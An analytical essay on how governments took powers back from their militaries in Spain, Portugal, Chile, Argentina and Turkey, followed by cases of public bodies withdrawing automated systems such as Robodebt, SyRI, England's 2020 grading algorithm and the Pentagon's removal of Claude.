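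Guarantees of internal autonomy carry the greatest risk in the long run. Portugal let the military alone decide promotions up to colonel, Turkey left most promotions to the high command, and Chile in 1989 put the rules on officers' careers into laws that a simple majority couldn't change. Such guarantees reassure officers who reasonably fear that a minister will promote his friends, as Thaksin did in Thailand. But they also let senior officers decide who will command the troops in twenty years. Spain did the opposite in 1985 and made the generals' promotion councils advisory.

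### Immunity in Argentina and Chile

Governments can grant immunity for past crimes without spending money, but it denies victims and their families justice. Argentina's first elected government after military rule refused to grant it. The generals left power in 1983 after ruining the economy and losing a war with Britain, and they gave themselves an amnesty before they went. Congress annulled it that December, days after President Raúl Alfonsín took office. Two years later a civilian court convicted five of the nine commanders who had ruled the country and sentenced two of them to life in prison.

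No mutiny followed that verdict, but one came after cases reached officers who still had troops or friends with troops. In December 1986 Alfonsín tried to limit the trials with a law that gave courts 60 days to bring new charges. Judges rushed to meet the deadline and charged several hundred officers. In April 1987 a major refused to appear in court, and Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico led a mutiny outside Buenos Aires to demand an end to the trials. Loyal units were slow to move against him. In June Congress passed another law, which presumed that most officers had only been following orders.

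The acquiescence condition helps explain the difference between 1985 and 1987. An officer who expects prison if he obeys has an *S* below zero. If *S* is −30, he accepts only when *p* is below 50/180, or about 0.28, instead of 0.44. Rico also had better odds because he wanted much less than a coup would have given him. Soldiers will more readily stay in barracks for a colleague facing trial than overthrow a president.

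Immunity ended most of the trials but not the mutinies. Rebels rose again in January and December 1988, by then as much against the army's own leaders as against the courts. The next president, Carlos Menem, pardoned many officers in October 1989, including the mutineers, but another mutiny followed in December 1990. This time loyal troops attacked the rebels and defeated them within a day, and a court later sentenced their leader, Colonel Mohamed Alí Seineldín, to life in prison. There were no more mutinies. Menem pardoned the convicted junta commanders a few weeks after the defeat, which may also have helped, but the timing suggests that the defeat mattered more.

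A pardon for abuses under a dictatorship also differs from a pardon for attacking a democracy. Spain's 1977 amnesty covered offences by Franco's officials, but the leaders of the 1981 coup attempt got long sentences, so *C*, the cost of failure, stayed high. The Republic, by contrast, had commuted Sanjurjo's death sentence for his rising and freed him under an amnesty in 1934. Two years later he was the intended head of the coup that began the civil war.

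Blair judges Argentina's handling of past crimes far less successful than Chile's. He says Argentine governments pursued their opponents and spared their allies, whereas talks between Chile's officers and civilians satisfied both sides that justice and reconciliation had been served. He covers this in one paragraph, and one of his coauthors had commanded Chile's army. It is hard to accept that both sides were satisfied, given the later quarrels in Chile.

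Chile's military regime decreed an amnesty in 1978 for crimes committed from 11 September 1973 to 10 March 1978, and the 1989 settlement left it in force. For years the Supreme Court closed cases as soon as it was clear that the crime fell between those dates, and it was still doing so on 19 August 1998 (CAIN, 2023). The following month, in the Poblete case, it accepted that a disappearance counts as an abduction until somebody finds the victim, alive or dead (Memoria y Justicia). If the victim was still missing, the crime had continued past the amnesty period and was not covered. The first officers to lose protection were therefore those who had hidden bodies to escape punishment.

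Pinochet was arrested in London in October, after the Poblete ruling, so the arrest can't have caused it. He had left command of the army that March, and the Supreme Court had new judges after the 1997 reform. Requa (2012), in *A Human Rights Triumph?*, also places the court's shift in the context of judicial reform and political change.

Politicians were much slower. In September 2006, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in the Almonacid case that the amnesty broke Chile's obligations. A witness in that case had said that Congress had never had a majority to set it aside. The government responded with a bill to reinterpret one article of the penal code. A later government announced that it would nullify the amnesty, but Global Issues' *Chile's Amnesty Law keeps Pinochet's legacy alive* (2015) complained that Congress was still debating the matter a year later. Two months after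 that, a judge made punishment possible again in the case the Supreme Court had closed in August 1998.

By 2026 Chileans were arguing about how to treat the officers whom the amnesty had failed to protect. President José Antonio Kast had campaigned to pardon soldiers serving sentences for abuses committed between 1973 and 1990. In July, congressional committees declined to schedule a smaller right-wing party's pardon and amnesty bills, according to Quiñones (2026) in *Ofensiva de libertarios se pone cuesta arriba*. Gómez (2026) reported in September that even some of Kast's allies had doubts about pardoning crimes against humanity. In October, Olave (2026) described a debate about whether presidents should have the power to pardon at all, in *Una discusión que se reabre*.

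### Which concessions ended by themselves

Some concessions ended without a confrontation with the army. Pinochet's right to remain army commander expired in March 1998. Erdoğan's promise to keep an officer in charge of the National Security Council's secretariat lasted about a year. Spain's transitional reserve shrank as its officers reached retirement age. The pact that kept Portugal's Council of the Revolution in place also let the next parliament revise the constitution, though politicians still needed two-thirds of the votes to do so.

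These concessions lasted only until a set date or the end of one person's career. Officers presumably valued them less for that reason, so a government may have to offer more at the start. Chile's copper income and amnesty had no such limit, and neither did the rules that let Turkish and Portuguese officers control promotions, so ending them required someone to gather the votes or persuade a court.

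Argentina's immunity laws had no end date. Congress annulled them in 2003 and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005, by which time the army was no longer able to mutiny. In Turkey, the generals who seized power in 1980 wrote their own immunity into the constitution's provisional articles, where it stayed until voters removed it in September 2010. A court sentenced the two surviving coup leaders to life in 2014, and both died the next year.

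## What membership of the EU and NATO did, and what followed when Turkey's prospects faded

Officers also respond to what foreign organisations offer, which a government controls much less than it controls pay or promotions. An outside anchor is a commitment to a foreign body that rewards reform or penalises its reversal. The main anchors for Portugal, Spain and Turkey were NATO and the European Union, which was called the European Community when Portugal and Spain joined. Chile had no comparable anchor.

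An anchor could work in three ways. The foreign body can offer membership in return for reform. It can make a coup more damaging, because the country would lose its membership or its chance of joining. It can also give soldiers respectable work abroad as an alternative to supervising politicians. In the acquiescence condition, the first two affect *S*, *V* and *C* as they did for Turkey's officers before 2005, while work abroad mostly raises *S*.

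Once a country has joined, the offer of membership can no longer encourage reform. After that, only the military's work abroad and the fear of losing membership can help a reform last.

### NATO membership by itself

Portugal's allies did not make democracy a condition of its NATO membership. The country was a founding member in 1949, when António Salazar had been dictator for well over a decade, and it remained a dictatorship until 1974.

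Turkey's leaders, by contrast, did reform in the hope of joining NATO. Eldem describes a law of 31 May 1949 that put the chief of the general staff under the defence ministry, less than two months after the alliance began without Turkey. Three days later the government set up a defence council of the prime minister, eleven civilian ministers and only one soldier. Turkey joined NATO in 1952. In 1960 young officers overthrew the government, and the constitution that followed took the chief of staff back out of the ministry. Ülgül and Demir list failed coup attempts in 1962 and 1963. The generals seized power in 1980.

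So the prospect of joining NATO helped cause a reform, but membership didn't make it last. Eldem adds that the lack of foreign sanctions or criticism after the 1960 coup encouraged officers to intervene again. Turkey's allies could no longer offer membership as a reward, and NATO's treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

Eduardo Serra, a former Spanish defence minister (not Narcís Serra, the minister of the 1980s), is more hopeful about NATO. In *La modernización de las Fuerzas Armadas* (2014), he argues that Spanish officers came to see the old habit of military risings as outdated because they met allied soldiers much like themselves who obeyed elected governments of every political colour. This is plausible for Spain, but Turkish officers had worked with the same allies for 28 years when they took power in 1980. Perhaps contact helps only officers already inclined to learn from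 it.

Soler i Lecha and colleagues conclude that NATO helped modernise the Spanish and Turkish armies, while the EU did more to democratise them. They also note that neither organisation made democratic control of the armed forces a condition of entry until 1993–94. Portugal, Turkey and Spain had all joined NATO before then, so their experience shows what effect NATO had when it required little of new members.

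### Spain and Portugal before 1986

Spain's government decided to apply to NATO in May 1981, about three months after the coup attempt, and Spain joined a year later. The Socialists had opposed membership with the slogan "OTAN, de entrada no", which could mean "no to joining" or "no, to begin with". In office they kept Spain out of the alliance's military structure and promised a referendum. Felipe González then campaigned to stay in, and won the referendum on 12 March 1986 with about 57% of the valid vote.

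These dates suggest that NATO did not cause Spain's main reforms. Spain joined while the joint chiefs still headed the chain of command, so entry was not a reward for removing them. Parliament then passed the defence law of 1984 and the court reforms of 1985 while nobody knew whether Spain would stay. NATO may have helped more with what came later. According to Eduardo Serra, joint arms programmes and peace missions partly made up for the powers officers were losing, and full military integration followed only under the government that took office in 1996.

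The European Community protected democracy more strongly than NATO did, since it admitted only democracies. Portugal and Spain both applied in 1977 and joined on 1 January 1986. A coup before they joined would almost certainly have ended the talks. Tejero and Milans del Bosch still attempted one in February 1981, when Spain was already negotiating. The likely loss of membership didn't deter them, presumably because they didn't value it, whereas Turkey's commanders in 2003 mostly did.

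The Community also did not set the timetable for Portugal's reform. The pact of February 1976 let the second parliament revise the constitution from 1980, and Portugal did not apply to join until 1977. Freitas do Amaral could use NATO as an example in 1982, arguing that other members put their armed forces under the government, though Portugal had belonged to the alliance for 33 years without doing so. In the later 1970s the army also formed a brigade for NATO, which gave some officers a new task after Portugal lost its colonies.

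After 1986, either country would have lost its place in the Community if it had a coup. This probably helped keep the reforms in place, but the effect is hard to show because no serious coup attempt followed to test it.

Ecevit (2020), in *Democratic Transitions and the Military*, doubts that foreign ties matter much. Spain ended up with a more obedient army than Turkey, contrary to conventional wisdom. Turkey had been in NATO since 1952 and had dealt closely with the Community since 1959, while Spain had to wait for both until after Franco's death. He thinks the balance between soldiers and civilians during each transition explains the difference. The comparison is good evidence that foreign ties do not in general make armies obey civilians. It is weaker evidence that an offer of membership has little effect, since in the early 1980s the Community was negotiating entry with Spain but not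 with Turkey.

### Chile without an offer

Chile removed its appointed senators through constitutional changes in 2005, although no organisation had offered it membership in return. It had signed trade agreements with the EU in 2002 and the United States in 2003, but neither required the changes. The right's expectations about future elections explain the timing much better than outside incentives do.

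Foreign pressure still mattered in Chile. Pinochet's arrest in London and the discovery of his bank accounts by American investigators weakened the army's supporters, though neither event gave anyone a reward for reform. Chile's armed forces also had work abroad, sending troops to the United Nations mission in Haiti in 2004, a year before the main reform. So a country doesn't need to join an alliance to give its officers a new role.

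Chile shows that reform doesn't require the prospect of joining a body like the EU, but Chile took fifteen years to do what Turkey's parliament did to Turkey's National Security Council less than two years after the constitutional amendment of 2001. An offer with a deadline can probably speed up a reform that politicians already have the votes to pass.

### Turkey once the offer had faded

Turkey is a test of whether reforms last when EU membership becomes less likely. Membership talks opened in October 2005, but in December 2006 the EU froze talks on eight of the 35 policy chapters because Turkey would not open its ports to ships from Cyprus. Political leaders in France and Germany also opposed full membership. Eldem finds that from then on, changes in the military's position were driven mostly by domestic politics rather than the EU.

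In the earlier example, a coup at even odds was worth −20 to officers who valued membership at 30 and expected any attempt to end Turkey's chances. If those chances disappear anyway, the same coup is worth 10. To make officers as willing to accept a reform as before, the government would have to cut *p*, the coup's chance of success, from 0.5 to one third through domestic measures, so that 180*p* − 80 again equals −20.

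The military showed an early sign of resistance on 27 April 2007, while parliament was choosing a president, when the general staff posted a statement on its website opposing Abdullah Gül, the governing AKP's candidate. The presidency fell vacant that year in any case, so the frozen EU talks may have had little to do with the statement. The government called an early election, presented itself as the victim of unelected elites, and raised its vote from 34% to 47%. The new parliament then elected Gül. As Wendy Hunter argued about Brazil, an army loses credibility when it makes a threat and doesn't follow through, and Turkey's army had also helped its opponents win.

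### The trials and the promotions they opened

The government's other method was criminal trials, for which it worked with the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. Many of these followers held posts in the police and the courts. According to Eldem, Gülen sympathisers appointed by the AKP largely shaped and controlled two huge conspiracy cases, Sledgehammer and Ergenekon. The Sledgehammer case led to 331 convictions. In the Ergenekon case, judges convicted 254 people in August 2013, including İlker Başbuğ, a former chief of the general staff, for trying to overthrow the government through a secret organisation.

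The Sledgehammer case collapsed in 2015 because its evidence was fabricated. In April 2016 the appeals court overturned the Ergenekon convictions and ruled that nobody had proved the organisation existed. By then the AKP and the Gülenists had fallen out over corruption investigations into ministers, and the government was blaming its former allies for framing the army.

The trials changed who commanded the armed forces. In July 2011 the high command resigned in protest at the treatment of detained officers, and Erdoğan took control of the top appointments. The forces lost 68 generals and admirals, about a fifth of the total, and the navy lost half its admirals. Even after the acquittals, only three of the 46 colonels whose promotions the Sledgehammer case had held up were promoted in August 2015.

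Convicting real plotters raises *C*. But an officer who may go to prison on false evidence whether or not he rebels has as little to lose from rebelling as Argentina's officers had in 1987. The trials could reduce *p* by removing possible plotters, but they also gave the remaining officers a reason to distrust the government and opened senior posts to people whose loyalties the government had not checked.

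Some of the legal changes in these years were easier to defend. In September 2010, 58% of voters approved constitutional amendments that let civilian courts try officers for crimes against the state and gave soldiers the right to challenge their dismissal in court. In July 2013 parliament finally rewrote the 1961 statute on protecting the republic to limit the forces' duty to defending the homeland against threats from abroad. This happened amid the Gezi Park protests and shortly after Egypt's army had overthrown its elected president, so ministers had good reason to consider whether the old wording might be used to justify a coup.

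### The coup attempt of 15 July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the armed forces tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. They flew jets over Ankara and Istanbul, fired on parliament and sent tanks into the streets. Erdoğan asked people to come out and resist, and troops shot into the crowds. The attempt was over in less than a day. At least 250 people died and about 2,000 were injured, according to AFP's *July 15, 2016* (2026).

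The plotters failed partly through incompetence, since they didn't take control of the main political and security institutions in Ankara. Carnegie Endowment (2016) gives more weight to public opposition. In 1980 many Turks welcomed the army as a way to end political violence, but in 2016 every party and even media hostile to the government opposed the coup. In an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post as *How the failed 2016 coup reshaped Turkiye's civil-military relations* (2026), a retired colonel adds that officers and soldiers also resisted.

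Turkey's prospects of joining the EU were already poor by the 2016 coup attempt, so hardly anyone taking part can have expected it to lose Turkey its chance of membership. This fits the idea that coups become more attractive as the prospect of membership fades. But most of the armed forces had as little reason to expect EU membership, and they didn't join the attempt. Something other than the EU was deterring most officers by then, probably some mixture of public hostility to coups, their own beliefs, and doubts about whether one would succeed.

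### Where the army's powers went

The government declared a state of emergency, which lasted two years, and reorganised the armed forces by decree, bypassing parliament. The table lists those decrees alongside the earlier changes, using Eldem's account.

| Date | What changed | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Troops lose a standing permission to act at home without civilian approval in certain conditions | Civilian authorities |
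| 2010 | Officers face civilian courts for crimes against the state | Courts |
| 2010 | Auditors get a law to inspect military property | Parliament, though the published reports reveal little |
| 2011–2013 | High command loses its hold on top appointments | Prime minister |
| January 2012 | General staff gives up its main electronic listening base | Intelligence agency under the prime minister |
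| 27 July 2016 | Gendarmerie and coast guard leave the military | Interior minister |
| 31 July 2016 | Heads of the army, navy and air force leave the chief of staff's command | Defence minister; president and prime minister can also give them orders directly |

The decree of 31 July also let the president choose a chief of staff who had never commanded one of the services. The government closed the military schools and, within months, dismissed 3,073 soldiers, including 158 generals and admirals. By September 2018, the purges had affected about 8,200 officers, according to Carnegie Endowment (2018).

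On paper, the 2016 decrees finally put Turkey's armed services under a minister, as Narcís Serra had done in Spain in 1984. Satana (2022) dates full civilian control of Turkey's armed forces to this period. But Serra had built up a civilian ministry first, whereas Turkey's ministry gained command of the services while career officers still filled many of its posts. In July 2018 the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, moved directly from that post to defence minister, and the next minister, Yaşar Güler, did the same in 2023.

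### Civilian control and democratic control

Democratic control requires more than officers' obedience to elected officials. As Soler i Lecha and colleagues define it, the executive directs the armed forces, while parliament and civil society supervise both the forces and the government. A president who can send troops anywhere without having to explain himself has civilian control but not democratic control, even if he was fairly elected.

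Turkey had only partly met this standard before 2016. Parliament's defence committee had a staff of four, including a clerk and a secretary. The defence ministry's budget request to parliament was two and a half pages long. Neither legislators nor the public could see the National Security Policy Document. Eldem concluded that civilian control depended on having a popular leader while the army was in disgrace, rather than on institutions.

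Voters then narrowly approved a presidential system in April 2017, during the state of emergency. From 2018 there was no prime minister, and the president appointed the cabinet. Military promotions can depend on politics under a president as well as under a junta, and Tank (2016) had already warned in *Lessons from the Turkish Coup Attempt* that the army's politicisation was continuing even though its political role was at its lowest point.

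### The officers who took an oath in 2024

A dispute over an oath shows how this works. On 30 August 2024, after the official graduation ceremony at the military academy, about 400 new officers raised their swords and chanted that they were the soldiers of Mustafa Kemal, the republic's secular founder. Some also took an older oath to defend a secular, democratic Turkey, which the academy had dropped in 2022. ABC News reported in *Turkish president vows to 'purge' military graduates who took a pro-secular oath* that Erdoğan promised to "purge" those responsible. In January 2025 the defence ministry announced that five graduates and three of their superiors had lost their posts (Associated Press, 2025).

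The ministry said the lieutenants had broken discipline and that the content of the oath was not the issue. Many democracies would punish officers for an unauthorised political display, and Turkey has particular reason to, because its officers have overthrown governments in the name of secularism. But the president had demanded a purge before the disciplinary board decided, and the board voted only five to four to expel them.

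The courts have mostly sided with the ministry. Cumhuriyet's *Karar verildi* (2026) reports that four of the lieutenants lost their cases, and that the fifth won and was reinstated, then was expelled again on the ministry's appeal. In June 2026, however, a court in Ankara annulled the expulsion of a lieutenant colonel, Halit Türkoğlu, because he had taken no part and the penalty was disproportionate, according to Haberler's *Kılıçlı Yemin Nedeniyle TSK'dan İhraç Edilen Yarbay Türkoğlu Göreve İade Edildi* (2026). Haberler's *AYM, kılıçlı yemin nedeniyle ihraç edilen 5 teğmenin başvurusunu yetkisiz buldu* (2026) reports that in November the Constitutional Court declined to hear the lieutenants' complaint because it lacked jurisdiction over the subject.

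The lieutenants now face a criminal case as well. Their lawyers had alleged that the board first voted seven to two against expulsion, then changed its decision under pressure from the head of the army. Prosecutors found no evidence of this and charged the five lieutenants with false accusation, which carries up to four years in prison. The indictment came the day after two of them discussed their expulsion in a broadcast, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish officers expelled after secularist oath face up to 4 years* (2026), which relays a report in the daily *Sözcü*. The government clearly controls the army, but it is much less clear that an officer can safely complain about how it does so.

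The EU can do little about any of this. In November 2025 the European Commission found that Turkey had not addressed the deterioration in democratic standards and judicial independence, and Turkey's foreign ministry rejected the finding (BTA, *Turkiye Rejects Rule-of-Law Findings in European Commission's Progress Report*). In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 381 to 107, with 171 abstentions, that accession could not restart without tangible progress (European Parliament, *2025 Commission report on Türkiye*). In 2003 and 2004 a complaint in the Commission's yearly report could lead to a new Turkish law within months. Turkey is still a candidate, but its officers and ministers no longer have much reason to expect membership.

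### Two readings of Turkey since 2005

One reading is that the reforms worked and a separate network was behind the coup attempt. Erdoğan called the night "a great victory of democracy" in an anniversary article quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Erdoğan says Türkiye 'stronger' 10 years after failed coup* (2026). Independent writers support part of this reading. Gurcan's *Tentative Transition* (2018) attributes the attempt to the Gülen movement, and Akar testified that his captors had offered to put him in touch with Gülen. Gülen, who died in 2024, denied any involvement. The attempt was also outside the chain of command, and Eldem reports that only 1.5% of the armed forces joined it.

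That percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because the participants included 152 of the 356 generals and admirals. Her figures date from the months after the attempt, when the authorities were still arresting people, so they may include some who were innocent. But even half that many generals and admirals would be a lot for a reformed army. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the network's rise to such high ranks. It rose partly while the government was its ally, and the fabricated cases had removed officers who stood in its way. Some of those wrongly imprisoned officers helped to stop the coup.

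The size of the purge is another problem. AFP, citing the Stockholm Center for Freedom, reports nearly 5,000 convictions for direct links to the coup attempt and more than 127,000 dismissals from the public sector, or about 25 for each such conviction. Removing a secret network might explain some of the difference, but it hardly explains why Turkey also needed a much stronger presidency.

On the other reading, Turkey removed the military's power without building other checks, so unaccountable power moved from the generals to the executive. The political scientist Ahmet Insel told AFP that the coup attempt sped up a shift to a "hyper-presidential regime". Parliament's weak committee, the rule by decree and the treatment of the lieutenants all fit this reading.

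This reading explains less well why Spain, Portugal and Chile took powers from their armies without a similar result. One possible answer is that they had stronger parliaments and courts. Chile strengthened its Constitutional Court in the same reform, though that court later drew complaints of its own. The reading also risks making the old army look like a check on abuse, although Turkey's generals had closed parliament in 1980, forced out a prime minister in 1997, and supervised politics without being accountable to anyone. It doesn't explain the date of the coup attempt, or why so many of Erdoğan's opponents resisted it. Erdoğan also had other opportunities to gather power, including the war with the PKK, which resumed in 2015. Insel himself said the authoritarian tendencies began before the coup attempt.

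The two readings are more compatible than their supporters suggest. A secret network could enter the high command because a few politicians and their allies controlled promotions and nobody examined how they used that control. Parliament could have questioned the appointments, and independent courts would probably have thrown out the fabricated evidence sooner. The EU had asked for some of these checks while the offer of membership still influenced Turkey, and its conditions applied to ministers as well as generals. When the offer faded, the government lost a strong reason to accept limits on its own power, though the army did not regain its old powers.

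Records of who recommended each new general between 2010 and 2015 would help settle how far the network rose through government favour and how far through its own deception. The danger has an older precedent, as Eldem lists the government's growing interference in promotions among the causes of the 1960 coup.

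## How public bodies have taken decisions back from automated systems

Unlike Turkey's generals, the programs that governments have used to calculate debts or exam grades had no aims of their own and could not try to stop a reform they disliked, so any resistance came from people. The counterparty is whoever must accept the return of a power or could resist it. In older cases from Australia, the Netherlands and England, it was the ministry or agency that had wanted the software. In 2026 the US Defense Department removed a modern AI model after a dispute with the company that supplied it.

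### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. It relied on income averaging, which took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But entitlement to benefits depended on what people had earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no work, and so could show a debt they didn't owe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful.

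The public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Tribunals rejected income averaging many times during that period, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those rulings had little effect because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level and the department didn't appeal against them. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept sending notices to other people.

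The scheme ended after legal aid lawyers took the case of one recipient, Deanna Amato, to the Federal Court. Days before the court declared her debt unlawful, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts by averaging alone. Officials would need other proof of a person's earnings, such as payslips, which they had normally looked for before 2015.

The government had expected Robodebt to save A$4.7 billion. InQueensland (2023) reports that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a loss of A$565 million before compensation. The government also wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at over 500,000, which presumably includes people who received a notice but never paid. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2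 billion, much of it refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The promised savings probably explain much of the delay. The inquiry heard that officials ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal, and a department that had promised the treasury billions had a strong reason to avoid them.

### SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud by combining personal data from many public databases. It had been in use since 2014, according to Human Rights Pulse's *Dutch court finds SyRI algorithm violates human rights norms in landmark case*. SyRI flagged people as worth investigating, and officials handled everything after that, including any decision to stop benefits.

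A coalition of civil society groups, a trade union and two authors sued the state in 2018. Privacy First, a member of the coalition, lists the members in *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*. Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, also submitted a brief to the court that warned of the threat to the poorest, according to the American Society of International Law.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life (The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020)). The government had refused to disclose how the risk model worked, so the judges could not check it, and they counted this against the state. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

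Investigators who had received SyRI's reports could still find cases in other ways, so the system didn't need an immediate replacement and stopping it probably did little direct harm. But the ruling covered only one law, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### England's exam grades

England reversed its use of a grading algorithm in four days. The government had cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic. Teachers sent the exams regulator, Ofqual, the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual set grades from the rankings and the school's past results, and ignored the teachers' grades. It kept the teachers' grades for very small classes, which helped private schools because they have more such classes.

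On 13 August students received their A-level results, which decide university places, and about 39% of the grades were lower than those their teachers had given. Students protested outside the education ministry, lawyers prepared claims, and members of the governing party complained. Scotland had abandoned a similar method on 11 August. On 17 August ministers and Ofqual gave every student the teacher's grade, or the calculated one if it was higher.

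The reversal came quickly, without a court ruling, mainly because voters were angry and replacement grades were already available. Ofqual had collected teachers' grades months earlier as part of its own procedure. Without them, the government would have needed weeks to gather new ones, but universities were filling their places that same week.

Abandoning the algorithm made the grades less valuable. About 38% of A-levels were graded A or A*, compared with 28% under the algorithm and 25% the year before. The change also left universities with more qualified applicants than places, and the government had to lift its limit on medical students.

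### The Pentagon and Claude

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Unlike the older systems, Claude can carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From late 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

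Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic had proposed in one meeting that the Defense Department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (Fortune, 2026).

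Even on Hegseth's description, this wasn't a reserved domain in Valenzuela's sense, because the Department could leave the arrangement whenever it liked. Anthropic could only refuse to sign a contract, and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The court found it undisputed that the company couldn't see the Department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was running on military systems.

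On 27 February President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months. Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove the products from all systems within 180 days.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Defense Department couldn't act as quickly because, until shortly before, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system able to run in its classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The military was also using Claude in its operations against Iran. In mid-March the Department's AI chief said it would take more than a month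 just to begin moving that work to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The government therefore still needed Anthropic while phasing it out. Hegseth had earlier threatened to use emergency powers to compel the company to supply Claude, and Trump threatened it with criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. Trump's threat may have been unnecessary, because Amodei had repeatedly offered, even before the break, to help the Department move to another supplier.

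On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said this included everything on Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence, which had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said the military still used Claude until early October, including against Iran (吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Both accounts can be right only if the remaining work was outside Maven. The Department confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Claude, a little over seven months after the order and about a month after its deadline.

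Courts had little effect on the timing, and the Department kept removing Claude while the cases proceeded. In August the California court ruled that the ban was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but it accepted that the Department was free to choose its suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

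There is more published evidence about the harm to the company than about the harm to the government. Anthropic told the California court that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The visible burden on the Department was months of work on systems that it was using in a war. Michael said that the change had "been great" and that users preferred the new models, but he had led the dispute and would have found it hard to say otherwise. His admission that relying on a single model had been a mistake is more convincing, because it reflects badly on his own department.

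Models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI took over the work, so this was a change of supplier and no decision returned to people. The case is good evidence of how long it takes to remove an AI system from an organisation that depends on it, but it doesn't show whether the staff could have managed without any AI system.

### Whether people can still do the work

In Australia, the Netherlands and England, people still knew how to do the task when the government withdrew the software. Teachers had been grading students all year, and Dutch investigators had kept investigating. When software has done a task for longer, the staff may have left or lost the skill, which is probably the main practical obstacle to taking a decision back. The closest evidence on this loss of skill comes from medicine.

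*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel at the end of 2021. The clinics then used AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

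Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If AI caused the whole fall, it cut experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within three months, which is alarming. But the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and other things changed too. Counting examinations with AI, the clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI was only about 25%, below the unaided rate before the change, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Doctors who had come to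 rely on AI could also have searched less carefully whether it was on or off, and the study can't separate these explanations.

The study also does not show whether the skill comes back. If doctors regain it after a few weeks of unaided work, an agency could plan for a slow month. Otherwise, it would need to retrain people or recruit others who learned the job before the software arrived.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.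 Sixteen pilots is a small group, but the pattern is worrying for public agencies, whose work is nearly all mental rather than manual. A caseworker might remember how to fill in a form but be worse at noticing errors in it.

An organisation can also lack expertise without any individual having lost it, as Chile did when it had too few civilian defence specialists. The Pentagon had a mild version of this problem. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The official was mainly complaining about how little the government's AI platform could do, but the comparison suggests how much output an agency could lose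 if its staff went back to working unaided.

### What made reversals quick or slow

| Case | Time to withdrawal | Legal ruling | Working alternative | Staff able to do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's grades | Four days from the results | None, though lawyers were preparing claims | Teachers' grades, already collected | Yes |
| Claude in civilian agencies | Days from the order | None needed | Ordinary work could continue | Probably |
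| Claude in the Defense Department | Just over seven months from the order | None needed | Not ready on classified systems at first | Untested |
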